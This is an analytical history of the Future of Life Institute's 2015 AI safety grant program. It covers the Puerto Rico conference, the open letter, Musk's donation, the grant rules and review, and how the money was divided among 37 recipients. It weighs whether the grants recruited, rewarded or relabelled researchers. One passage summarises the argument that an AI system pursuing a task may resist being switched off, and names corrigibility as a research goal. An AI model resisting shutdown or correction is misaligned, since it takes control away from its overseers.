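# The Future of Life Institute's 2015 AI Safety Grants: Did They Recruit Mainstream Researchers or Reward Views Already Held?

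## The open letter, Musk's donation and how the grants were awarded

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a small non-profit in Boston, ran a grant program for research on keeping artificial intelligence (AI) safe and beneficial as it became more capable. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, supplied most of the money, and Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, added $1,186,000. About 300 researchers applied. On 1 July 2015 FLI announced 37 winners. Most were computer scientists, and the rest included philosophers and an economist. In *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), Open Philanthropy described the program as the first to explicitly seek mainstream academic work on the subject.

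Before 2015, AI safety was studied mainly by a few organizations outside mainstream computer science, such as the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. Their members worried that AI systems matching or exceeding human abilities could, at worst, cause human extinction. Most academic computer scientists worked on other things. Did FLI's grants lead some of them to share this worry, or did the money mostly go to people who already did? The answer depends largely on what particular recipients had said and done, but also on the program's rules, which set what applicants had to believe, promise and have published beforehand.

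### The Puerto Rico conference

Five people founded FLI in 2014: Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology; Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz; Viktoriya Krakovna, then a doctoral student in statistics at Harvard; Meia Chita-Tegmark, who studied developmental psychology at Boston University; and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn had also co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. Volunteers did nearly all of FLI's work.

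The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held its first conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. According to FLI's annual report, *Making a Difference* (2015), 79 people took part and Tallinn "single handedly funded" the event. The organizers did not admit journalists and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission. A contributor to the forum LessWrong noted in *Slides online from The Future of AI* that FLI did not make the meeting public until it was over.

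The guest list leaned toward established AI research. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists eleven people on the scientific organizing committee, nine of whom worked in AI: the three founders of DeepMind, research directors at Google and Microsoft, and four professors. None came from the Future of Humanity Institute or MIRI, but members of both attended and had a prominent place in the program. A session on the economy covered how to spread the gains from automation, and others dealt with law and the prospects for human-level AI. A Sunday afternoon session was titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which an AI system improves its own design, becomes better at improving it, and quickly surpasses human abilities. The speakers were Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity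 Institute, the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman, Tallinn, and Musk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, sat on the panel.

Thirteen of the 37 grant winners appear in the group photograph from the Puerto Rico conference, and a fourteenth, MIRI's Benja Fallenstein, has an entry in the booklet of participants' biographies, the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015). FLI had therefore invited more than a third of the winners to Puerto Rico before the program existed, so they were not all strangers who answered its call. The overlap is weak evidence that the conference changed anyone's mind, though, since the organizers presumably invited people they expected to be interested.

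### What the letter claimed

The open letter circulated among the participants, according to an Oxford guest's account on the Future of Humanity Institute's site (2015), and FLI made it public that month. The signatories of the short letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Future of Life Institute, 2015), agreed that AI research was progressing steadily and that its effect on society would probably grow. They recommended more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial", explaining that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", and said researchers could begin on concrete problems immediately.

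The letter refers to the danger only as "pitfalls" and doesn't mention extinction, machines that surpass people, or when any of this might happen. FLI chose that tone on purpose, at least in its name. Tegmark told a reporter that the founders had avoided calling it the "Existential Risk Institute" because "we want to emphasize the positive" (The Christian Science Monitor, *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising*).

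The letter was mild enough for people with very different views to sign. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Ilya Sutskever, all leading figures in deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks, which by then was driving progress in speech and image recognition), as well as Bostrom and Yudkowsky. *AI Magazine*, the journal of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), reprinted the letter that winter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), with an editor's note that nearly 7,000 people had signed. FLI reported more than 8,600 signatures by the end of the year. An engineer who worried about crashes in self-driving cars and a philosopher who expected a superintelligent machine to end the human race could both sign without compromising their views, so a signature is poor evidence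 of what a later grant recipient believed about extinction.

The letter came with a longer attachment, and there the more dramatic possibilities do turn up. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, drafted it with help from many participants. Stuart Russell, of Berkeley, co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Daniel Dewey was a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute. The first part of the attachment covers short-term priorities: jobs and inequality, liability for autonomous vehicles, autonomous weapons, privacy, and four kinds of technical work. Those four are worth having straight, since FLI carried them over into its call for proposals:

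- Verification means proving that a system has the formal properties its designers specified.
- Validity concerns whether a system that meets its specification still behaves badly, as when a robot vacuum cleaner, told to collect as much dirt as possible, dumps its dirt out and collects it again.
- Security is protection against manipulation by outsiders.
- Control is the ability of people to step in and correct a system after it has started running.

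The second part turns to systems that surpass people at most cognitive tasks. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark argued that few researchers would confidently call the probability of such systems negligible, though they did not claim it was high. They pointed to the poor record of such predictions (Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933). Even a small probability, they argued, justifies a modest research budget, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. They then described the control problem that Bostrom and MIRI had worked on. A system pursuing a task has a reason to avoid anything that would stop it from finishing, including being switched off. They called for work on "corrigible" systems, which would not resist being shut down or altered.

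On human extinction, "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" mostly quoted others. It cited a Stanford study whose framing document had raised the question of whether superintelligent systems could "threaten humanity", and a 2008–09 AAAI panel that had reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion. The signatories had therefore signed a letter whose attached document treated the AI-risk community's worry as a legitimate research topic, while noting that leading computer scientists doubted it.

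### Musk's pledge

Musk's announcement followed on 15 January. In the press release, which Siegel (2015) reposted on the robotics site Robohub as *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, Musk gave his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". He said he agreed with them and was committing $10 million. By FLI's account, the letter came first and prompted him to give.

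Musk had spoken in the intelligence explosion session eleven days before the gift was announced, and CSER (2015) called him a "CSER advisor" when it reported the gift. He already had ties to the organizations most worried about AI. The letter gave him a list of respected names and let FLI present the money as a response to computer scientists' own request.

CSER expected most of the money to go to technical AI research, and the rest to economics, law, ethics and policy.

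### What FLI asked for

Applications opened on 22 January, a week after the pledge, according to FLI's *January 2015 Newsletter* (Galef, 2015). In its request for proposals, *Grants RFP Overview* (Future of Life Institute, 2015), FLI offered what it called a first wave of about $6 million to researchers at universities and other non-profit institutions. Projects could last up to three years and would start on 1 September.

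FLI offered two kinds of grant. Project grants, of roughly $100,000 to $500,000, were for small groups working on one problem. Center grants, of roughly $500,000 to $1.5 million, were for establishing a research center on AI policy, including forecasts of how AI would develop. FLI expected to spend about 50% of the money on computer science, 20% on policy, 15% on law, ethics and economics combined, and 15% on education, but it could change these shares depending on the quality of the applications.

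The money would pass through a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. This is an account from which a charity pays out grants that an adviser recommends, which is why FLI's lists describe amounts as "recommended". FLI also limited overhead, the portion of a grant that a university keeps for buildings and administration, to 15%. It told applicants that at this rate a $250,000 grant should pay for as much research as a significantly larger one from a US federal agency.

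FLI judged proposals by whether they were "topical" and "impactful". To be topical, research had to aim at making AI more robust or beneficial rather than more capable. Among topical proposals, FLI gave priority to work that would keep AI beneficial "even if it comes to greatly supersede current capabilities". This clause brought the concerns of Bostrom and MIRI into the rules. Applicants could satisfy it by addressing advanced future AI directly, or by working on a near-term problem whose solution would probably be among the "important first steps toward long-term solutions".

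The near-term route was open to many researchers. A specialist in software verification or uncertain reasoning could use it by adding a paragraph on why the work would matter more as AI systems grew stronger. FLI's list of sample topics covered the four technical headings above, as well as liability, autonomous weapons, privacy and employment, but not superintelligence. Applicants did not have to state a belief about extinction.

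FLI was blunter in the call than the signatories had been in the letter. Its opening paragraphs mentioned the concern that AI might replace humans "on the job market and perhaps altogether", and warned that the creation of human-level AI would be the biggest event in human history but "might also be the last". Academics who applied had therefore probably read FLI's plain statement of the extreme risk. Their willingness to take its money is some evidence that they were open to the idea, though openness is much less than agreement.

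"Impactful" meant expected benefit per dollar. FLI listed eight factors, including scientific merit, the chance of success multiplied by the importance of success, possible effect on careers, and public outreach. It also listed the lead researcher's qualifications "with respect to the proposed topic". This would ordinarily favor people with a record in the field, and in 2015 hardly anyone outside the AI-risk community had one.

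Applicants had to submit up to five representative publications and could add up to five on the proposed subject, but FLI told them that "prior relevant publications are not required". It said it wanted researchers to "enter relevant research areas where they may not have had opportunities before". This is the best evidence that FLI meant to recruit. However, the statement appears in the instructions for a curriculum vitae, not in the criteria for winning. FLI did not make newness to the subject a criterion, so reviewers who followed the rules could accept newcomers but had no reason to prefer them.

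Another rule affected whether the grants would fund work that would have gone ahead anyway. FLI wanted to "complement, not supplement, conventional funding", and told applicants that projects well suited to its grants would generally be poor candidates for funding from the National Science Foundation, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, or corporate laboratories. Finalists had to list all their current and pending support and explain how the proposal fitted their present research program, which gave reviewers information they could use to spot old projects under new titles. Francesca Rossi, a computer scientist at Padova and one of the winners, said on the day of the announcement that the program "fills a gap" in international funding. She and Russell, another winner, were members of FLI's scientific advisory board.

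### How the reviewers chose

The first round closed on 1 March, 38 days after applications opened. Applicants had to submit only a project summary of 300 to 500 words, a short budget and a curriculum vitae. A panel screened these and, around 21 March, invited the best applicants to write a full proposal of up to 15 pages by 17 May. Outside experts then reviewed the proposals in confidence, and a panel of scientists ranked them in late June.

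By FLI's count, 300 researchers requested a total of $105 million, an average of $350,000 each, and 16 reviewers assessed the applications. The annual report does not name the reviewers. About one in eight applicants received funding, and the awards came to about 6% of the money requested.

Open Philanthropy followed the process closely from the start. Howie Lempel, its program officer for global catastrophic risks, had been in Puerto Rico, and he read the first-round applications with help from Dario Amodei, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Nothing in Open Philanthropy's account indicates that Amodei sat on FLI's own review panel, but his view that the applications were good helped bring in the extra money.

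Lempel and his colleagues concluded that $6 million would leave promising proposals unfunded, and around May they told FLI to expect at least $1 million more. They attended the June panel meeting, concentrated on the proposals at the margin, and settled on $1,186,000, enough to fund everything the panel had placed in its strongest group. FLI had to spend Musk's $6 million at a rate of $2 million a year for three years, so every one-year or two-year project would have left some of the later money unspent. Open Philanthropy's grant could cover short projects, and its staff persuaded many other applicants to spread their budgets over a longer period.

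They also had complaints. They found fewer very strong first-round proposals than FLI had led them to expect. Some applicants could not tell which research was eligible, and others did not know whether they were supposed to negotiate the 15% overhead limit with their universities. The more serious problem was budgets. Open Philanthropy summarized FLI's advice to finalists as a warning that proposals under $100,000 had a better chance. The email itself described a sliding scale, in which FLI expected a much higher success rate for $250,000 projects than for $500,000 projects, and a significantly higher one again for $100,000 projects. It ended by urging applicants to "do whatever you can to lower your project's budget". Ten of the 32 project grants were below $100,000, the approximate minimum in the call, and the largest was $342,727.

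For a professor with a large laboratory, a 15-page proposal was a lot of work for a small sum at a low overhead rate. Open Philanthropy's staff spoke with several applicants who were thinking of dropping out for this reason. Those applicants stayed, but some proposals from leading institutions that the staff thought were strong dropped out between the rounds. The staff suspected that the grant terms contributed to this, and that it might partly explain why deep learning was "somewhat under-represented" among the winners. They never got to ask the applicants who had left, so they could not confirm this.

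Only one of the 37 funded titles, by Fuxin Li of Georgia Tech, mentions a deep network, and none of the four deep-learning researchers named above as signatories led a funded project. If the program aimed to reach mainstream AI researchers, it largely missed those in deep learning, the fastest-moving part of the field. The reasons may have been paperwork and money rather than a lack of interest among those researchers.

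The many connections among the people and institutions involved raise the question of whether the process favored insiders. Dewey, who had helped to draft the research priorities, also helped to run the competition while he worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, which led the winning bid for the only center grant. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) put that award at £1 million, shared with CSER. Open Philanthropy disclosed that five applicants had links with the Future of Humanity Institute and that MIRI had submitted two proposals, and it listed friendships between its staff and people at both organizations.

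The funder concluded that the panel had judged on quality, "without unduly prioritizing" either mainstream academics or the existing AI safety field. This conclusion deserves some weight because the funder's staff had read the proposals and the written panel reports and were willing to criticize FLI on other points. But the funder was assessing its own grant, on a page that FLI's staff reviewed before publication. The rejected proposals are confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether a stronger newcomer lost to a better-connected applicant.

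### How much money there was

FLI and others have published several totals for the program, mostly because they counted different things. The 1 July announcement, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015), gives "about $7 million" for the 37 teams. The same text also appears under the Future of Life Institute headline *$11M AI safety research program launched*.

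| Figure | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Siegel | Musk's whole pledge |
| $11 million | Future of Life Institute | Apparently the pledge plus Open Philanthropy's grant, rounded |
| About $6 million | Future of Life Institute | Musk's money for the first wave |
| $7,186,000 | Arithmetic | First wave plus Open Philanthropy's grant |
| $7.1 million | Future of Life Institute | Money "awarded" to the 37 teams |
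| About $7 million | Kumar | Planned awards to the 37 teams |
| $6,704,830 | Sum of the listed awards | 32 project grants, one center, four conference and education grants |

The $7.1 million in the annual report appears to be the money available, rounded down, rather than the money awarded. The 37 awards listed in the same report total $6,704,830, which is $481,170 less than the two funders contributed. Review costs are too small to explain the gap, since peer review took at most 2% of the $2.9 million FLI spent in 2015, or less than $60,000. Musk's rule about equal yearly spending is a likelier cause because it made some of his money hard to allocate, but the annual report doesn't confirm this. The total of the listed awards is safer for calculating shares and averages because it includes only money assigned to a recipient.

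On that basis the center took 22% of the money, close to the fifth that FLI had expected to spend on policy. The conference and education grants took under 7%, less than half of what FLI had planned for education. The remaining $4,756,023 went to the 32 project grants, an average of about $149,000 each. FLI paid most recipients in installments. The first installments, paid in 2015, totaled roughly $2.6 million across all the teams, and later payments depended on progress.

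The first round of grants used only part of Musk's donation. Kumar wrote in July 2015 that FLI would spend the remaining $4 million on whichever areas proved most promising. The Future of Life Institute (2018) later announced a second round, which focused more narrowly on the safety of human-level AI, and described both rounds as part of the original $10 million.

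## Three accounts of what the grants did: recruitment, reward and relabelling

The people behind the program have described its effect in ways that are hard to reconcile. FLI said it had drawn researchers into a new field. Musk said he was backing researchers who already thought safety was important. In 2017 Open Philanthropy's staff wrote that they had grown more worried about academics who put a safety title on work they would have done anyway. This section calls these accounts recruitment, reward and relabelling. Each could be true of some recipients and false of others.

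### Recruitment

FLI gave its account in its annual report for 2015. Tegmark wrote that FLI was "delighted to have helped the beneficial AI movement go mainstream", and FLI described its 300 applicants as people who wanted "to be part of the new field of AI safety research". It also cited a *Washington Post* article that called 2015 the year the movement went mainstream, though that claim is more about publicity than about what researchers were doing.

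Tegmark had wanted this from the start. In an interview published by Wiblin and Harris (2022), *Max Tegmark on how a ‘put-up-or-shut-up’ resolution led him to work*, he said he used to complain that people weren't taking AI safety seriously and that it "needed to be more mainstream". He said that on 1 January 2015 he resolved to stop complaining about anything he wasn't trying to fix, and that this led him to start FLI and hold the Puerto Rico conference. The dates can't be right, because the conference opened the next day and FLI already existed. But he was speaking seven years later and may have had the wrong year, and the motive agrees with what he had written earlier.

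That earlier statement, in the epilogue of his book *Life 3.0* (2017), is more modest. SuperSummary's study guide to the book quotes Tegmark as saying that the conference was meant to shift the conversation "from worrying to working". Researchers were to stop arguing about how worried to be and agree on projects they could start right away. On this view, a computer scientist who thought human extinction a silly idea could still count as a recruit if he or she began working on a safety problem. The rules of the call suited the aim of recruiting people to the work without persuading them to share the worry.

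Open Philanthropy, which valued the program for reaching out to mainstream academics, had similar hopes. It wanted to avoid rejections that would leave talented people "demoralized or unmotivated" to work on AI safety later. Its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) listed the benefits that staff believed the program had brought. It had prompted researchers in neighboring fields to consider what they might do on safety, made the subject seem more legitimate, and opened lines of research that others could build on. The staff said they were uncertain how large these benefits were. As a rough indication of how many researchers had encountered the subject, they cited FLI's count of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that recipients had organized or attended. These counts are limited evidence of the program's effect, because they don't separate papers the grants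 made possible from papers that would have been written anyway.

The number of applications is no better as evidence. Tegmark (2015), in *AI grant results*, called the response "overwhelming" for a program with such short notice and such an unusual topic. But the first-round application was short, and one would expect many applicants whether FLI had awakened a new interest or a few hundred academics had seen a chance to fund research already under way.

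A better argument for recruitment is that FLI may have influenced people who never received a grant. According to Open Philanthropy, an official at the National Science Foundation, the main US funder of academic computer science, contacted Russell partly because of the open letter. Russell then argued for wording similar to FLI's in one of the foundation's calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy's staff did not know whether the grants had played any part, and the letter alone might have been enough. Still, FLI could have changed the field in this way even if most of its 37 winners carried on as before.

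If the recruitment account is true of the winners themselves, they should have said little publicly about AI risk before they applied, turned their research to new problems once the money arrived, and kept working on them after the grants ran out.

### Reward

On the reward account, FLI paid people who already agreed with it. The best evidence is the program's own publicity. In July 2015 FLI attributed Musk's gift to the "widespread agreement" he had seen among the letter's signatories, which was also the reason Musk had given. By his own explanation, then, the researchers' concern came before the money. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) also fits this account. It lists the conference and the letter as examples of "sustained activism from the AI community", which would make Musk's gift a response to the researchers' requests.

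The agreement that impressed Musk was partly FLI's own product. The Future of Humanity Institute noted that Tegmark had helped draft the letter, and the letter's mild wording had made it easy to sign. Musk's remark therefore does not show what the 37 winners thought of the larger danger.

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, described the field's finances in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), which he updated after the letter appeared. He called MIRI the most important source of funding and research on the general problem, and noted that it relied mostly on charitable contributions. Some other people worked on the subject on time their employers had paid for with other work in mind. Hibbard supported himself with his pension. If there were more people like him, a grant program in 2015 was bound to attract them. The reward account isn't much of a criticism in their case, because the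 money would have let them do as a job what they had been doing in their spare time.

Nobody seems to have argued in print that the 2015 grants rewarded views already held. The account is an inference from the order of events and the overlap between the Puerto Rico guest list and the list of winners. Open Philanthropy came closest to arguing this in 2017, when its staff judged that some grants had gone to people in the effective altruism community who would have been "somewhat likely to pursue similar projects" without them. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and time, and many regard advanced AI as one of the most serious dangers.

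The reward account can draw on related complaints from critics. *What we need Elon Musk's billion-dollar AI non-profit to actually do*, published in Splinter when Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015, objected that most safety research dealt with physical dangers and that too little money went to making AI systems sensitive to social norms. The article mentioned Musk's support for FLI in making this point. The objection is half right about FLI's grants, since several winners proposed to work on ethics but none of the 37 grant titles mentions bias, discrimination or fairness.

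AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, made a broader version of the argument in a position paper. It argued that the belief that superintelligence is an urgent threat influences how funders allocate resources. As recent examples, it cited OpenAI's grants since 2023 for work on controlling superhuman systems and $336 million that Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety.

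A third body of criticism concerns the community itself. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how a group with roots in effective altruism spread its ideas, looking at career advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on their study to describe close-knit networks that rely heavily on trust and reputation and risk an "epistemic monoculture", in which everyone comes to think alike.

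Applied to FLI, the argument would be roughly that a wealthy donor takes his view of AI's dangers from a small circle and gives money to a non-profit run by its members, who pass it to people they know. The resulting papers then give the circle's view an academic authority it didn't have before, while research on harms the circle cares less about goes unfunded. I find this coherent, but the 2015 program fits it badly in one respect, since most of the winners were computer scientists with established careers elsewhere.

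*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) also records cruder attacks, including the accusation that Musk raises alarms to sell products or win an arms race, and one writer's description of FLI as among the "halfscammy organizations" that MIRI had inspired. The survey replies that Musk gave his $10 million two years before anyone made the arms race charge. That is some evidence of his sincerity, but it has no bearing on whether the recipients already agreed with him.

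### Relabelling

Open Philanthropy cautiously held the relabelling view. Among the lessons it had learned by 2017, it wrote that it had become "somewhat more concerned" about proposals that "nominally address issues relevant to AI safety, but in practice continue other work". It gave no names because it did not want to damage anyone's reputation, and it did not claim that the practice was common among FLI's grant winners.

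I still give this worry a good deal of weight, because the people who put it in writing had good reason to think well of the program. Dewey had helped FLI run the competition and was by then Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI. Amodei had sat on FLI's review panel, though the 2015 account of his role did not make this clear. FLI's staff read the page before publication.

The near-term route in FLI's call left room for relabelling. A professor who had spent ten years on software verification could add a paragraph about future AI to a proposal for the next stage of the same project. Nothing in the application would be false, but the professor's research would not change.

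Open Philanthropy contrasted relabelled projects with attempts "to identify or solve open problems in AI control or reliability". This contrast gives a more useful test than relevance to safety, since nearly any work on reliable software is relevant. A project passes if the researcher took up such a problem because of the grant, even with familiar tools, and fails if the researcher was already working on it.

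The size of the grants gives the account some support. Many of the projects ran for three years on an average of about $60,000 a year. Open Philanthropy's staff were surprised, because they would have expected a single graduate student to cost more, and they planned to ask why. A sum like that is better suited to supplementing existing research than to starting a new line of it. But FLI had urged finalists to cut their budgets, so the small grants don't show that researchers were only adding to work already under way.

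Seth Baum, who received one of the grants to model how superintelligence might come about, distinguished two ways of getting researchers to pursue beneficial AI. *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (Baum, 2017) describes extrinsic measures, which are constraints or incentives that work even on people who don't want to do the research, and intrinsic measures, which make people want to do it. In the working paper that preceded the article, Baum argued that intrinsic factors can decide whether extrinsic measures succeed. A grant is an extrinsic measure, and if a researcher relabels existing work to win one, it has changed the wording of a proposal without changing the researcher's interests.

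### Four questions that separate the accounts

The awards varied enough that all three accounts could be true at once. Baum's project was explicitly about superintelligence, while Alex Aiken of Stanford proposed to build programs for probabilistic reasoning that come with proofs of their correctness. One account is unlikely to explain both, so it makes sense to consider recipients one at a time and ask four questions about each.

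| Question | Recruitment | Reward | Relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| What had the recipient said about AI risk before applying? | Little or nothing | Clear public concern | Little, or general remarks about reliability |
| Did the research change? | Yes, toward problems new to the recipient | Not much, unless lack of money had held the recipient back | Only in titles and introductions |
| What would have happened without the money? | Work on earlier subjects | Similar safety work, perhaps slower or on another donor's money | The same work with ordinary funding |
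| Did any change last? | Yes, beyond the end of the grant | The concern lasted, as it would have anyway | The safety language faded with the money |

The best evidence of reward is what a recipient had said beforehand, but the kind of concern they expressed matters. Soon after Musk's gift, Oregon State University reported that its professor Thomas Dietterich, who later won a grant, welcomed the money and thought basic mistakes, breakdowns and cyber attacks were more realistic risks than machines that run amok. His prior concern therefore differed from Bostrom's. A statement from February 2015 predates the application deadline, but FLI's conference or letter may have prompted it, in which case FLI was rewarding a view it had just helped to create. The absence of an earlier statement proves little, since most computer scientists had no occasion to write about the subject.

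Recruitment differs from relabelling in that the research itself changed, and the obvious way to check is to compare publications from before and after September 2015. Hibbard's account suggests that some people had worried about AI for years but began working on the problem only when FLI paid them. The grant both rewarded a belief they already held and recruited them to the work, so they belong under both accounts.

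Nobody can observe what would have happened without the grants. In 2015 Open Philanthropy thought it "relatively likely" that some of the projects would have found other funding, but "far from clear" that most would. The evidence has to be indirect, such as whether a recipient had other grants for similar work or whether other funders were paying for research on the same topic at the time.

Lasting change is easier to observe but harder to credit to FLI. *Activism by the AI Community* records that OpenAI opened in December 2015, the Center for Human-Compatible AI in August 2016 and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence that October, all while the first grants were still running. A winner who was writing about safety in 2018 might have been doing so because of a 2015 grant, or because the field by then had jobs, colleagues and other money. A winner who had dropped the subject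 by 2018 is simpler to interpret, and counts against recruitment.

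## Who received the money

FLI could not recruit researchers who already worked on catastrophic risk from AI, and it could hardly reward long-held views in people who had never dealt with the subject. Deciding between the recruitment and reward accounts therefore starts with the list of winners.

The 37 winners fall into three groups based on their careers up to January 2015. Twenty were academic computer scientists who had established their reputations outside the AI-risk community. Ten belonged to that community or were close to it. The other seven worked on ethics, law, economics, psychology or logic. Winners' beliefs did not affect the grouping, and at least one of the computer scientists, Russell, had publicly warned about AI before 2015.

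| Group | Awards | Total | Share | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic computer scientists | 20 | $3,443,721 | 51% | $172,186 |
| AI-risk community | 10 | $2,515,999 | 38% | $251,600 |
| Others | 7 | $745,110 | 11% | $106,444 |

These amounts, and those in the tables below, are what FLI recommended in its annual report for 2015. Some recipients may have received less. FLI's *Grants F.A.Q* (2015) told applicants that a committee would review multi-year grants every year and would probably end some, cut others and offer more money to a few. That may be why FLI's current page on the first round, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives the total as $6.5 million, about $205,000 less than the sum of the recommendations.

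### Academic computer scientists

| Recipient | Project | Institution | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning | University of California, Berkeley | $342,727 |
| Francesca Rossi | Safety Constraints and Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Making Systems | University of Padova | $275,000 |
| Percy Liang | Predictable AI via Failure Detection and Robustness | Stanford University | $255,160 |
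| Stefano Ermon | Robust probabilistic inference engines for autonomous agents | Stanford University | $250,000 |
| Vincent Conitzer | How to Build Ethics into Robust Artificial Intelligence | Duke University | $200,000 |
| Thomas Dietterich | Robust and Transparent Artificial Intelligence Via Anomaly Detection and Explanation | Oregon State University | $200,000 |
| David Parkes | Mechanism Design for AI Architectures | Harvard University | $200,000 |
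| Andre Platzer | Faster Verification of AI-based Cyber-physical Systems | Carnegie Mellon University | $200,000 |
| Manuela Veloso | Explanations for Complex AI Systems | Carnegie Mellon University | $200,000 |
| Daniel Weld | Computational Ethics for Probabilistic Planning | University of Washington | $200,000 |
| Michael Wellman | Understanding and Mitigating AI Threats to the Financial System | University of Michigan | $200,000 |
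| Bas Steunebrink | Experience-based AI (EXPAI) | IDSIA, Switzerland | $196,650 |
| Brian Ziebart | Towards Safer Inductive Learning | University of Illinois at Chicago | $134,247 |
| Michael Wooldridge | Towards a Code of Ethics for AI Research | University of Oxford | $125,000 |
| Fuxin Li | Understanding when a deep network is going to be wrong | Georgia Institute of Technology | $121,642 |
| Alex Aiken | Verifying Deep Mathematical Properties of AI Systems | Stanford University | $100,813 |
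| Benjamin Rubinstein | Security Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems | The University of Melbourne | $98,532 |
| Moshe Vardi | Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work (conference) | Rice University | $69,000 |
| Adrian Weller | Investigation of Self-Policing AI Agents | University of Cambridge | $50,000 |
| Bart Selman | Scaling-up AI Systems: Insights From Computational Complexity | Cornell University | $24,950 |

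Several of these people held or had held top positions in the field. Dietterich was president of AAAI and Veloso was a past president. Rossi was president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, and Vardi edited *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computing magazine. Weller, by contrast, had only recently finished a doctorate, after holding senior positions in bond trading at Goldman Sachs, Salomon Brothers and Citadel.

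Only six of the 20 had attended FLI's Puerto Rico conference: Dietterich, Parkes, Rossi, Russell, Selman and Weller. The other 14 received $2,351,044, about 35% of all the money. Because they had not attended, they are the first place to look for real recruits, though some of them had signed the open letter.

It is also the first place to look for relabelling, since many of the 14 proposed work within their own specialties. FLI anticipated this problem in its FAQ, where it answered a hypothetical applicant who asked whether it was all right to "repackage" a mainstream research program. FLI replied that it was "very sensitive to the problem of 'fishing for money'", would not fund such proposals, and would not renew any that it had funded by mistake. The rule was clear but harder to enforce, because reviewers would have had to tell a new line of research from an old one with a new introduction.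 Open Philanthropy's concern about relabelling in 2017 suggests that its staff didn't think proposals always showed the difference.

Russell is the hardest member of the group to place. His textbook and academic posts make him about as mainstream as a computer scientist can be. But the University of Cambridge (2014) listed him, along with Tegmark and Stephen Hawking, as a member of CSER's advisory board eight months before the Puerto Rico conference. He had also helped draft the research priorities behind the call. He stays with the computer scientists because he made his reputation long before he joined any organization concerned with catastrophic risk.

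### The AI-risk community

| Recipient | Project | Institution | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence | University of Oxford | $1,500,000 |
| Benja Fallenstein | Aligning Superintelligence With Human Interests | Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $250,000 |
| Owain Evans | Inferring Human Values: Learning "Ought", not "Is" | University of Oxford | $227,212 |
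| Owen Cotton-Barratt | Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety | Centre for Effective Altruism, Oxford | $119,670 |
| Anna Salamon | Specialized rationality skills for the AI research community | Center for Applied Rationality | $111,757 |
| Seth Baum | Evaluation of Safe Development Pathways for Artificial Superintelligence | Social & Environmental Entrepreneurs | $100,000 |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Summer Program in Applied Rationality and Cognition | Stanford University | $88,050 |
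| Paul Christiano | Counterfactual Human Oversight | University of California, Berkeley | $50,000 |
| Katja Grace | AI Impacts | Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $49,310 |
| Kaj Sotala | Teaching AI Systems Human Values Through Human-Like Concept Learning | Theiss Research | $20,000 |

Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute and in 2014 had published *Superintelligence*, his book on the dangers of machines that surpass people. Fallenstein and Grace both worked at MIRI. In the conference booklet, the Future of Life Institute described Fallenstein's subject as "Friendly AI", a term used at MIRI for advanced AI with goals that are good for people. Fallenstein's grant had the same title as MIRI's research agenda and funded work MIRI was already doing. In the abstract, Fallenstein promised to continue "preliminary efforts" on two of the agenda's problems.

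At MIRI, Grace had studied historical cases of abrupt change. Her project AI Impacts, on when human-level AI might arrive and what would follow, was already running. *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) reports that the Future of Humanity Institute gave it another $8,700. Together, the two grants paid for one part-time researcher until September 2016.

Baum had co-founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in 2011. Sotala had co-written a survey for MIRI of proposed responses to catastrophic AI risk. Salamon had worked at MIRI before she helped found the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches people to reason better. She proposed a workshop for 45 promising AI students, arguing that cognitive biases are especially likely to distort judgments about advanced AI. Cotton-Barratt worked at an effective altruist organization and addressed his proposal to "the AI safety community".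 He wanted to model which kinds of safety research the community should fund, depending on how soon human-level AI might come.

Social & Environmental Entrepreneurs and Theiss Research, listed beside Baum and Sotala, seem to have handled the money for people without a university post. FLI allowed this, and told applicants that a lack of academic credentials or publications would not disqualify them. The rule helped newcomers in principle, but it also suited members of a community that did much of its work outside universities.

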